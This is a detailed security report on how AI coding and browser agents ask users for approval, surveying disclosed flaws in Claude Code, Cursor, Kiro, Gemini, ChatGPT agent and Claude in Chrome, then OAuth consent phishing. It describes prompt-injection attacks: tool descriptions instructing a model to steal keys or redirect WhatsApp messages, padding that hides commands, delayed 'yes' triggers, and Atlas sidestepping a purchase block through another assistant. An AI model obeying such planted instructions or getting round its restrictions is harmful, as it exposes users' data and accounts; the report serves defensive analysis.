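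Anthropic needed several attempts to stop links from bypassing Claude Code's file restrictions. Before version 1.0.120, Claude Code could follow links to open files that the user had explicitly forbidden, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025). NVD describes a similar bypass that Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.7. Anthropic's documentation says that before version 2.1.268, if a user forbade access to a folder using the path of a link to it, the rule didn't apply when the agent used the folder's real location.

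The harness also needs a safe response when it can't work out where a path leads. According to NVD, Cursor's mistake was to continue with the unresolved path. Claude Code's file tools now refuse the operation. Somebody could also change a link after the user approves the write but before the harness makes it. Anthropic says its tools check again, when they open the file, that the path still leads to the approved location. This is a limited form of binding that ties the approval to one place on the disk.

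### Showing the destination and waiting for an answer

Adversa AI considers displaying the resolved path the most valuable fix. Claude Code's editing tools now also reject any request to edit a path that is itself a link, and direct the model to the target. The model then has to make a new request with the real file's name, so any approval dialog for that request will show that name. A write can still reach a file through a linked folder. If such a write would land outside the project and needs approval, the prompt shows the resolved path, according to the documentation.

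Even the full path won't help someone who doesn't know that a configuration file can start programs. Wiz recommends an explicit warning when a write would land outside the project, so that a change to the list of login keys looks clearly different from a change to a local settings file. This is useful, but SymJack shows that some dangerous files are inside the project and need their own warning. Ordinary code can keep a list of these files, so the warning doesn't have to depend on the model.

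Wiz also recommends writing nothing before the user approves. A developer might write the change first so that, in a project with a saved history, the user can try it in place and go back to the earlier version if needed. This is risky for a file of login keys, because an attacker might log in before the user has read the change, and clicking "Undo" would then remove the key but leave the attacker logged in. The harness could avoid this by keeping the proposed text in a temporary copy and changing the real file only after the user approves.

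### A repair that covered some files

Adversa AI compared two consecutive versions of Claude Code, 2.1.128 and 2.1.129, to see what changed after its report. (Anthropic had rejected the report, and it disagrees with Wiz about when its first link warning appeared.)

| Where the link led | Version 2.1.128 | Version 2.1.129 |
|---|---|---|
| The project's MCP configuration | No warning | A sensitive-file warning that showed the link's path instead of the target's |
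| The agent's settings folder in the project | No warning | A warning that named the folder |
| The user's global configuration for the agent | No warning | A warning that gave the file's full path and called it sensitive |
| A private login key outside the project | The path of the link's folder | No main warning, and the key folder appeared only in an option to always allow access to it |

Adversa AI says in its summary that the new version shows the real destination. Its comparison shows this clearly for the global configuration, but less completely for the settings folder. For the MCP configuration, users got a warning about a sensitive file but still couldn't see which one. A user who thought they were copying a video might well have dismissed the warning as a mistake.

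In the worst case, the login key, the key folder's name appeared only in an answer option that granted permanent access, so a person who chose the plain "Yes" could easily miss it. Testing only the global configuration would have suggested that Anthropic had solved the problem, so a useful test of a fix like this needs to cover different kinds of target.

The October documentation describes stricter behaviour than Adversa AI saw in version 2.1.129. But this is the vendor's account of how the product should work, and the earlier flaws also involved rules that didn't work as intended.

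### Why shell writes are harder to check

When an agent uses an editing tool, the obvious place to look for the destination is the file name in the tool call. A shell command can write to a file in many ways, such as copying or moving a file, redirecting a program's output, or starting a program that can write anywhere. Adversa AI recommends that harnesses treat the common forms as writes and apply the same checks to them as to the editing tools.

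Anthropic has gradually extended Claude Code's permission checks to more forms of command. Claude Code checks the destination when a command redirects its output to a file, and since version 2.1.269 it has also checked the files written by "tee", a program that saves a copy of its input. In July 2026, Anthropic made the checks stricter for several more forms of command, including any command over 10,000 characters (Anthropic, 2026). It was still adding checks on 9 November, when it extended the path checks for the copy and move programs to commands that name them by their full location instead of their short names (Anthropic, 2026). Both spellings run the same program, but a check that works from the command's text has to recognize each one.

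No list of commands will be complete. Anthropic says its file rules don't cover a script that opens files itself, and recommends a sandbox for such cases. A sandbox is a restriction the operating system enforces on a program and everything it starts. It applies to the actual write, so the wording of the command and the name of the link don't matter. The UT Austin slides describe Claude Code's sandbox as off by default.

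On 30 October, Anthropic added a separate setting that makes the editing tools refuse any path outside the project and other permitted folders. The setting doesn't cover shell commands, so an attack could still use the kind of route that SymJack used. A sandbox would cover both editing tools and shell commands, but it would have to block writes to the right places. Several of the configuration files in Adversa AI's tests were inside the project, where an agent normally needs to write, so a sandbox would have to protect those files individually.

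## Installation and trust prompts that leave out what they permit

A standing approval covers a whole category of later actions. For example, an agent may ask Ana whether she trusts a project's folder, whether to install an MCP server, or whether it can always run a certain command without asking. Coding agents would be tedious without standing approvals, because a developer would have to answer a dialog for almost every step.

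A standing approval can go wrong either because the prompt leaves out something the approval permits or because the thing Ana approved changes after she answers. In several of the cases below, the attacker doesn't need to mislead a model, because ordinary code displays the prompt and then starts the attacker's program.

### Trusting a folder

When a developer first opens a project in a coding agent, the agent usually asks whether they trust the folder. The project may contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. As in SymJack, each command runs with the developer's full permissions.

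Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, compares this prompt in four coding agents that run in a terminal. In all four, a project could start its own MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the prompt. "Yes" was preselected, so the user could accept by pressing Enter. The prompts differed in how much they revealed.

| Agent | Did the prompt mention MCP servers? | Did it list them? |
|---|---|---|
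| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt included a warning that the project's MCP configuration could run code, and an option to trust the folder while leaving the servers off. The newer prompt omits both. It asks whether the user created or trusts the project, and adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "here" is misleading, because an MCP server can also read login keys, cloud credentials and other projects on the same machine.

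Claude Code can ask about each MCP server separately, but a project could include a settings file that approved them in advance. But if a project tried to use a setting that turns off approval requests for the agent's own tools, Claude Code showed a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. Adversa AI argues that the MCP setting is more dangerous because the server starts before the model has done anything. Anthropic replied that the settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning adds a layer of defence to one of them.

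Anthropic also declined the report as a whole. It holds that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's entire configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but says users can't give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't mention.

How much the omission matters depends on what the developer was going to do next. If Ana was going to build and run the project anyway, its code would have had the same permissions, and a fuller prompt might not have protected her. But if she opened an unfamiliar project so that the agent could check whether it was safe, she would have run a stranger's program before getting an answer.

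Gemini CLI's prompt is the most informative of the four, but the project's author chooses the names in its list, and a malicious server can have a dull name such as "linter". A useful list would also include the commands. Adversa AI recommends a separate prompt for MCP servers, with "no" as the default. It also recommends that agents ignore any project setting that approves the project's own servers. The second change seems more valuable because it works even if Ana barely reads the folder prompt.

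Anthropic had fixed three related flaws in the six months before the report. One of them, fixed in October 2025, let MCP servers start before the user had answered the trust prompt. Each fix dealt with one setting, and Adversa AI wants Anthropic to review every setting that a project can supply.

Amazon Q Developer started a project's MCP servers without any prompt until Amazon patched it in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*.

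### Installing a server from a link

Cursor accepts links that open the editor and offer to install an MCP server. The link contains the server's name and the command that starts it. Cursor shows an installation dialog and runs the command if the user accepts. Since July 2025, researchers have repeatedly found ways to keep users from seeing the full command.

In versions before 1.3, the dialog left out the command's arguments, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail*. If it showed only the name of a shell, for example, the user would learn almost nothing about what the command would do, however carefully they read the dialog. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025) lists version 1.3 as the fix, and a US government assessment attached to the record in August 2025 reported no known exploitation.

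The second flaw, found by the security startup Cyata, let an attacker make Cursor present an installation as Playwright, a popular tool for automating browsers, while running other commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025). Cursor patched it within two days. NVD's *CVE-2025-64106 Detail* confirms that in versions up to 1.7.28, specially made links could bypass the standard warnings and hide the commands. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) adds that the victim didn't see the correct warning. That suggests Cursor had more than one version of the dialog and a link could open the wrong one, though neither record explains this.

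The repair for the missing arguments was incomplete. Cursor added them to the dialog, but in a box only one line high. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (2026) showed that a long run of blank space after a harmless beginning would push the rest of the command past the right edge of the box. Checkmarx's attack used the same padding trick vertically. The horizontal version still worked on Cursor 3.9.8, the latest version when the report came out on 15 July.

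Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an internal one from 27 April, so it had known of the problem for about eleven weeks. It agreed that the cause was "single-line text box rendering that enables content to scroll out of view". Adversa AI suggests wrapping the text over several lines, making blank space visible, or showing the command's length beside a button that displays the whole command. I prefer wrapping because it doesn't rely on the user noticing a number or pressing a button.

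In another version of the attack, the link looked like an invitation to review a colleague's code. The dialog still showed that an MCP server, supposedly GitHub's, was about to be installed, but it appeared during a familiar task. Adversa AI estimates that links like these give an attacker only a modest advantage over ordinary phishing. It is mainly concerned about how much an attacker can reach from a developer's machine.

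Proofpoint, another security company, also tested Cursor's installation links as a phishing method, but did not bypass the prompts. According to Adversa AI, the dialog in Proofpoint's test showed the real command. Users who accept a harmful command even when they can see it need some other protection, such as an employer's list of the only MCP servers that Cursor may install.

### Connecting a tool

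Once a server is running, the model reads its tool descriptions to decide which tool to use and how. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in these descriptions, an attack it called tool poisoning. The model reads the whole description, while the user typically sees a simplified version.

The researchers connected Cursor to a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description instructed the model to read private files and pass their contents as an extra argument. Cursor asked for approval before using the tool, but the dialog showed little more than the tool's name. Even when expanded, the dialog didn't show the full input and showed none of the login key the model was about to hand over, so a careful user couldn't have discovered the theft from it.

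A second demonstration, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), used a legitimate server that let the agent read and send WhatsApp messages and another server that belonged to the attacker. The attacker's tool description contained instructions for the model to change the recipient of any outgoing message and append the user's chat history. Cursor's dialog then showed a phone number and a message that appeared to be just "Hi". The chat history was further along the same line, after a long blank space.

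Unlike the dialog for the adding tool, this one did contain the evidence, which a user could have found by scrolling right or checking the number. But Cursor hid the scroll bar, and few people would recognise a contact's number without a name beside it. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, asks developers not to hide horizontal scroll bars.

The agent in this attack used the legitimate WhatsApp tool, which the dialog named correctly, and never used the attacker's tool. Connecting a server therefore lets its operator add text to what the model reads during unrelated tasks, even if the user refuses every request to use the server's own tools. Invariant Labs points out that running the server in a sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the attack works through the tool description alone. Even an installation prompt that shows the server's full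 command leaves out the operator's ability to do this.

Invariant Labs also carried out an attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained instructions. This exposed the user's contacts but took more work. The researchers suspect that models give less weight to a tool's output than to its description. If so, an attacker gains an advantage by persuading someone to connect a tool. Neither report gives a success rate. Invariant Labs sells security software for agents.

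Showing people the full descriptions and arguments would help, but only partly. A server can still hide text with the control codes that Trail of Bits tested, and the model can encode stolen data as seemingly meaningless characters. In the WhatsApp case, the user would then learn more from the recipient's number than from the message. Ordinary code could at least flag a number that isn't in the user's contacts.

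### Changes after the answer

Even a complete and accurate prompt can't protect Ana if somebody later replaces what she approved. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports a flaw in Cursor that allowed this kind of replacement. The security company Check Point, where the three work, calls the attack MCPoison.

Cursor asked the user to approve each MCP server in a project once, and stored that approval under the server's name. Someone who could edit a shared project could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the command but keep the name. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and again every time the colleague opened the project.

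The attacker needs permission to change the shared project, which a stranger usually doesn't have. A dishonest colleague would have it, and so would anyone who had taken over a colleague's account.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. Any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt.

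This is a simple form of binding. Cursor doesn't have to determine whether a change is dangerous, which would be hard to do reliably. But harmless edits also produce prompts, and a user who has approved ten of them may not read the eleventh closely. Showing the old and new commands together would make a harmful change easier to spot.

The configuration also contains only part of what runs. If an approved command starts a script stored in the project, an attacker could change the script without changing the command, and comparing configurations would show no difference. The same is true of a command that downloads the newest version of a package. Charikov and colleagues don't say whether Cursor detects either change.

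Tool descriptions can change in the same way. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker's server first gave a harmless description that the user could inspect, then switched to the malicious one the second time it started. The command that started the server didn't change, so Cursor's later fix for MCPoison wouldn't necessarily have caught the switch. Invariant Labs found that some agents showed users the first description but didn't tell them when it changed.

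Invariant Labs recommends that agents pin the server's version and its tool descriptions. To pin a description, the harness computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, when the user approves it. If the hash later differs, the description has changed and the harness can ask for approval again. Willison likewise wants agents to show users the original descriptions and alert them to any change.

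When the server runs on somebody else's computer, pinning lets the harness check that a tool's description is the same, but not whether the operator has changed the program behind it. A tool that only looked up the weather last month might now also keep a copy of everything the agent sends it.

### The gap between check and use

MCPoison is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which software checks something and later acts on it as if it hadn't changed. With an approval dialog, Ana's reading is part of the check. After she approves a single command, an attacker may have only seconds to change something before it runs, but if she approves a server for a project, the attacker may have months.

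A harness can close the gap by keeping a private copy of what Ana approved and using only that copy. It can also compare the current version with the approved one immediately before using it, as Cursor now does with server configurations.

Engineers sometimes use the same name for a mismatch between a check and an action when nothing changes between the two. *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, by ahacker1, describes an edit that also moved a file. Copilot was supposed to ask before changing sensitive files, but its check covered only the file's old location, and the edit wrote to the new one. Keeping a private copy of the request wouldn't have helped, because the request never changed. The check and the edit needed to use the same code to work out which files would change.

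A harness can also act without waiting for the user's answer. In *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, Fishbein (2026) describes this flaw in Kiro, a code editor from AWS. Hidden text on a web page could make Kiro's agent add an MCP server to its own configuration without asking. Most of the attack involved skipped approval, but in some cases Kiro showed a pop-up saying that the configuration had changed and asking the user to approve it. Kiro loaded the new configuration whatever the user answered, so someone who refused could reasonably think they had stopped the server when it was already running. AWS told the researchers in April 2026 that it had fixed the flaw, and they confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130.

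### "Always allow"

Many approval dialogs include an option to always allow an action. The harness must then determine whether later actions match the approved one, and it can get this wrong. Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI exploited a crude version of this comparison. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) reports a similar flaw in Cursor from version 1.3.4 until version 2.0. If the user had allowed one harmless command, an attacker could place another command inside it, and Cursor would run both without asking.

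The user can also misjudge an action that the harness matches correctly. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* warns that data could leak through an agent allowed to post unsupervised to only one private channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Users might think this is safe because outsiders can't read the channel. The advisory also suggests that many users allow more unsupervised actions as they come to rely on the model, which it calls the "normalization of deviance".

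Sometimes a standing approval comes from someone other than the user. Claude Code accepted a list of permitted tool calls from a project's settings, so the project's author could choose "always allow" for everyone who trusted the folder. Adversa AI recommends accepting such lists only from outside the project, such as from the user's personal settings. In the meantime, a developer or employer can set the list in Claude Code's managed settings, which a downloaded project can't override.

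## Confirmations in browser agents

A browser agent operates websites for its user by clicking, typing and moving between pages. It often works in accounts the user is already signed in to, so it may be able to send an email or change an account setting without entering a password. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their agents ask the user before taking some of these steps.

An approval dialog that doesn't mislead the user is harder to write for a browser agent than for a coding agent. A coding agent's harness can at least show the command it is about to run. A browser agent's next action may be a click, and what the click does depends on the website. Suppose Ana asks her agent to sign her up for a newsletter on an attacker's page. A dialog that read "Click Subscribe" would be accurate, but the attacker chose both the button's label and what it does.

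### Deciding when to ask

OpenAI relied largely on training for confirmations in ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained the model to ask for confirmation before completing actions with real-world effects, such as buying something or sending an email. The model has to recognize from the page that the next click will place an order, and stop. This can work on shopping sites the developers didn't know about. But the same model reads the attacker's page, and planted instructions that change its plans could also cause it to skip a needed confirmation.

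The alternative is ordinary browser code that always asks the user when a defined event occurs. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a mixture of the two methods in Google's agent, Gemini in Chrome. Chrome checks each address against a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and the agent needs the user's permission to visit one. It also needs permission to sign in through Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Planted text has no obvious way to change the list.

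Parker makes a weaker promise about purchases, payments and messages. Before these, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or let the user complete the step. A browser can recognise a bank's address, but websites have no common way of marking payment buttons, so the check before a payment presumably depends partly on a model recognising the button. Chrome's check on visiting a bank's site is therefore firmer than its check on payments.

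Google also uses a second model to veto actions that don't serve the user's request. This model receives a summary of the proposed action but no raw web content, so an attacker can't address it directly in the way Checkmarx warned about with guardrails. The attacker could still try to influence the first model, which proposes the action.

A fixed rule also has to cover every route to the same result, including actions by other agents. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes an attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in which the agent filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that restrictions kept Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order.

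### How often ChatGPT agent asked

OpenAI's 2025 system card gives figures for how often ChatGPT agent asked when it should have.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking before any relevant action | 91.0% |
| Asking before editing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% |
| Asking before sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Asking before completing financial transactions | 100.0% |
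| Tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, tested by hand | 8 of 8 passed |

Two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, scored 90.8% and 92.1% on the first test, so the new agent's 91.0% was no clear improvement. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct confirmations as failures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentages.

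These are good results for an agent that is trying to do what its user wants. The tests measured whether the agent asked for confirmation, not whether its question described the action correctly. OpenAI reported the results as a measure of protection against the agent's own mistakes, although it also lists confirmations among its defences against prompt injection.

In separate injection tests, the agent ignored irrelevant planted instructions in 95% of cases when it used its visual browser. It resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. One version of Operator did better, resisting 80% and 75% of these attempts. OpenAI notes that these figures cover the model without the filters and other safeguards around it.

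Neither set of tests shows how often an agent that has already followed a planted instruction still asks for confirmation, or how often that request accurately describes the action. These rates would matter most for assessing the risk of falsified approvals.

OpenAI has since replaced the product. Its *ChatGPT agent* help page directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose browser runs on a remote computer. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card each have a section on user confirmations during computer use, so the 2025 figures are best treated as historical.

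### The current rules

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser handles permission to open a website separately from approval of an action. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks by default before it opens a new site. The user can instead let ChatGPT judge each address, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Whichever setting the user chooses, the agent still asks for approval of a booking or payment. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the same separation.

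ChatGPT's desktop app has another browser, in which websites can offer tools directly to the agent. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT in this browser explains what sensitive information it would share, where that information would go and why. It asks for approval immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the site or the task.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude writes a plan that lists the websites it will visit and the approach it will take, and the user approves the plan or asks for changes. In automatic mode, Claude checks its own actions and asks only when needed. The third mode skips approvals.

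| Product | Access to websites | Questions about particular actions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Asks before each new site by default | Steps that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, such as bookings and payments |
| ChatGPT desktop browser | Asks before interacting with a site | Sharing personal information, purchases, deletions, permission changes and messages |
| Claude in Chrome, manual mode | Asks the user to approve a plan that lists the sites | Sensitive steps, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information |
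| Gemini in Chrome, as of December 2025 | Asks before sites on a fixed list | Sign-ins with a saved password, purchases, payments and messages |

Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases, so Claude doesn't ask users to approve them. If the prohibition holds, it is stronger than requiring confirmation, because a misled user can't approve a purchase.

Anthropic's guide is inconsistent about when Claude asks for approval. It first says that in manual mode Claude asks before each action, then says that Claude acts independently once the user has approved the plan. It also says that Claude never pauses in the mode that skips approvals, but lists three kinds of action that need explicit permission in every mode. A user who read only one of these passages could easily expect Claude to ask in cases where it doesn't.

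Perplexity doesn't seem to have published comparable rules for its browser, Comet. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports that, in a test in early 2026, Comet typed text into a page at the user's request but wouldn't fill in a password. Perplexity may have changed this behavior since.

### What the user can check

The most reliable evidence about a web action is usually the site's address, because the browser gets it from its own connection, not from the model. When the agent reaches a sign-in page in ChatGPT's cloud browser, OpenAI says the user can see the address and a preview of the form, and inspect the live site, before typing a password. A separate model also checks the request for signs of phishing. The password then goes to the remote browser without passing through the agent's model.

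This protects the password better than the account, because the cloud browser stays signed in after the task, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* emphasises. When Ana responds to one accurate sign-in request, she therefore gives the agent access during later tasks too, much like the standing approvals in coding agents. After that, she depends on the agent to ask about each important action.

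If an attacker owns a page, its contents are weaker evidence than its web address, because a preview of the attacker's form shows only what the attacker wants Ana to see. But in many attacks, the planted text is on one site and the harm happens on another, legitimate one. In Zenity's Amazon case, Amazon's checkout page would presumably have shown the changed delivery address, but a question in chat about whether to order the items could have left it out.

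Chrome's option of handing the last step to the user is useful for this reason. In Parker's example, the agent puts T-shirts in a cart, stops at the payment page and offers a "Take over task" button. The user then sees the shop's own page and places the order directly. This is slower, and Ana could still overlook the address, but she no longer has to rely on the model's account of the order.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether code or the model writes the desktop browser's explanation of what ChatGPT will share, where it will go and why. Ordinary code could copy the data and destination from the pending request, but only the model can supply the reason.

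### What users saw in the disclosed attacks

In most published attacks on browser agents, the researchers do not describe the agent asking for confirmation, so the attacker had no request to falsify. Examples include *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's report on Comet for Brave, a rival browser maker; Roesner and Kohlbrenner's theft of data through Atlas; and nearly all of Zenity's demonstrations.

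Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers in January and February 2026 to see how their agents treat the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content. An agent that can see several sites at once may carry information across that boundary. The researchers planted simple instructions on harmless test sites they had built, and report that agents often blocked these attempts by asking for explicit confirmation first. They don't give a rate.

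They also describe a case in which the user agreed. Instructions in a frame (a page embedded in another page) led Claude in Chrome to change text on the surrounding page, which came from a different site. It did so only after a researcher answered "Yes" in the chat to a request to follow the instructions. The confirmation seems to have been accurate, and the researcher knew what would happen, so nobody was deceived. But the case shows that a one-word reply in the chat was enough to let instructions from one site change a page from another.

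Claude asked this question even though the researchers had switched on the setting that let it act without asking. The question therefore probably came from the model's training rather than the product's approval setting. The model's caution here is reassuring, but a more persuasive injection might have prevented the question. The researchers warn that their simple attempts are weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a skilled attacker.

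In August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Zenity says its attack on Claude, which began with a malicious email, worked even in the "ask before acting" mode, which Anthropic now calls manual approval. Zenity doesn't say what the user saw, so it's unclear whether the attack falsified a confirmation. Claude might have asked nothing after the user approved a plan, asked a misleading question, or asked an accurate one to which the user agreed. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* sensibly advises readers not to rely on the permission pop-up because this mode failed, but the failure isn't evidence that the pop-up contained anything false.

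An earlier test by Zenity suggests one explanation. According to Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension*, Claude visited Wikipedia although the approved plan didn't include it, and Zenity called the plan a "soft guardrail". Anthropic's guide says that Claude uses only the websites in the plan and asks before departing from it. If browser code had enforced the list during Zenity's test, the visit would have triggered a request for approval. A plan that only the model enforces just predicts what the agent will do, and a planted instruction can change what the agent does after Ana has agreed.

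Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend asking the user again right before sending an email, even if the user approved a plan earlier. By then the browser can show the recipient and text, which a plan written at the start of the task can't contain.

None of these browser reports clearly shows injected content rewriting a confirmation, as it did in Checkmarx's attack on Claude Code. Researchers may not have needed to try, since many of their attacks worked without any confirmation. The closest documented case involved an ordinary question in a conversation with Google's Gemini chat app.

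### A "yes" to a different question

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported the problem to Google in December 2024. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* recorded it as an incident in February 2025. Gemini can save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains that Gemini generally refused to use sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves these facts, while processing a document from an untrusted source.

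Rehberger got around this by delaying the action until the user's next message. He planted instructions in a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. The summary ended with an offer to say more about Einstein. If the user replied "yes", Gemini saved several false facts about the user. The user had agreed to hear more about Einstein, but Gemini treated the reply as a request to save the memories.

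The meaning of "yes" depends on what came before it. In this conversation, the attacker had supplied both the question about Einstein and a condition about saving memories, so "yes" could refer to either. Gemini acted on the condition, which also covered the answer "no", so a user who turned down the offer could have triggered the same action.

A careful reader might have noticed the attack's condition in the text of the summary, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved something. Google judged both the likelihood and the impact of the attack to be low. False memories are a fairly mild harm, but the same confusion would be more serious in an agent that could send messages or make payments.

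Under OpenAI's rule for its desktop browser, instructions from a website can't authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. The principle is right, but Rehberger's attack shows why it is hard to apply. The authorisation appeared to come from the user, who had typed "yes". To apply the rule, the agent would have to work out which question the user was answering and who had written that question.

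Embrace The Red recommends explicit confirmation before Gemini saves a memory and before any sensitive action once a conversation contains untrusted text. This helps only if the user cannot confirm by answering "yes" to another question in the same chat.

### Typed replies and buttons

When Ana types a reply, the model determines what she has agreed to. With an "Allow" button, the software around the model can instead bind her approval to one pending action by storing that action, linking the button to it, and carrying it out only if she presses the button. Earlier text in the conversation then can't change what "Allow" refers to, and a "yes" to another question doesn't approve the action.

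Claude in Chrome's permission prompts offer fixed choices: allow one action, always allow actions on the site, or decline. ChatGPT's prompts for connected apps also offer fixed choices, including "Deny" and "Allow once", according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. For important actions in the cloud browser, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT asks "in chat". That could mean the user types an answer or clicks a button in the conversation, and the two would give quite different protection against an attack like Rehberger's.

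Ana's click on a button identifies the action she approved, but the text above the button may still be false. As in coding agents, that text should come from the pending action rather than the model wherever possible.

A website can draw a convincing imitation of a permission prompt inside its own page, so a real prompt should appear in a part of the browser that pages can't draw on. The agent must also be unable to press the prompt's buttons, which takes care to ensure because agents are built to press buttons. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call for a secure interface that ensures only a real user can take certain sensitive actions.

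Typed replies have an advantage, because Ana can write "yes, but send it to my office" or ask why the price has changed. A browser could keep this advantage by letting her discuss the action in the chat and then showing the final version, with the new address, above a button. She would have to answer twice, which is probably acceptable for a payment but would soon become tiresome if she had to do it for every click.

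## OAuth consent phishing as a precedent

People may approve something they would otherwise have refused even when the permission prompt comes from trusted software, lists exactly what they are granting and has a fixed "Accept" button. This has happened for years with OAuth, a standard that lets an outside application use someone's account without learning the password. The user grants access on a consent screen, a page from the company that runs the account, such as Google or Microsoft. In consent phishing, an attacker gets someone to use a genuine consent screen to give a malicious application access to their account.

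### How a grant works

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes a user who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on another website. Without OAuth, she would have to give the printing service her password. The service could then do anything in her account, and she could stop it only by changing the password, which would also lock out every other service she had given it to.

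With OAuth, the grant usually works like this:

1. The printing service sends her browser to the identity provider, the system that signs people in to the photo website. The request identifies the service and names the permissions it wants, such as permission to read photos.
2. The identity provider checks who she is and shows her the consent screen.
3. If she agrees, the provider sends her browser back to the printing service with an authorization code, which works once and expires quickly.
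4. The printing service exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that stands for the permissions she granted. A web application normally has to supply a secret of its own as well, so a stolen code isn't enough.
5. The service sends the token with each request for photos, and the photo website checks that the token allows it.

Access tokens usually expire, but the provider may also issue a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

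### Who supplies each part of the screen

Microsoft documents where the parts of its own consent screen come from.

| Part of the screen | Who supplies it | What a malicious developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application's name and logo | The developer | Copy another company's, since Microsoft doesn't validate who owns them |
| Publisher's name and "verified" badge | Microsoft, after checking the publisher | Try to pass the check under a false identity |
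| List of permissions | Microsoft, from the application's request | Choose which permissions to request, but not hide any |
| Description of each permission | The service that holds the data | Nothing, although users see it only if they expand the entry |

If the publisher hasn't been verified, the consent screen shows "Unverified" instead of a publisher's name. It still shows the application's name and logo, so text from an unknown developer appears next to Microsoft's own text on a Microsoft page.

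The standard leaves much of this to providers and users. Hardt tells providers to authenticate applications where possible and to show the user who is asking, for what and for how long. The user then has to review this information and decide. In a November 2011 email discussion, before the standard was final, Mark, a contributor to OAuth's list of threats, agreed that the list didn't cover phishing applications that register with a provider. He considered registration outside the standard's scope, but compared the problem to the malware then appearing in Android's app store, which he attributed to a lack of vetting.

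### Accurate permissions, false applicant

According to Microsoft, a consent phishing attack typically begins with an email containing a link. The link leads to the provider's own consent screen, rather than the fake sign-in page used in ordinary phishing, so a person who checks the web address sees the correct one, and nobody asks for a password. Microsoft also says that people have seen many of these screens and are used to accepting them. Consent phishing is much less common than password phishing, so fewer people know to look for it, although Microsoft's threat analysts had earlier reported a continued increase in such emails.

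In consent phishing, every permission on the screen can be accurate. Microsoft gives the example of a county fair app that emails a user's plans to their friends, and so needs access to the user's contacts and permission to send mail. A dishonest company could request the same two permissions and send advertisements to all of those contacts. The permissions wouldn't help a user distinguish the two apps, because they describe what an app can do and not what its developer intends. A long list isn't a reliable warning either, because honest developers often request permissions they don't need, to save work or to allow for features they may add later.

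A provider also has to make sure that the user sees the consent screen. Hardt warns of clickjacking, in which an attacker loads the consent screen invisibly on top of a page with decoy buttons. A user who clicks a decoy actually presses "Authorize." Providers can prevent this in most newer browsers by forbidding other sites to embed the consent screen.

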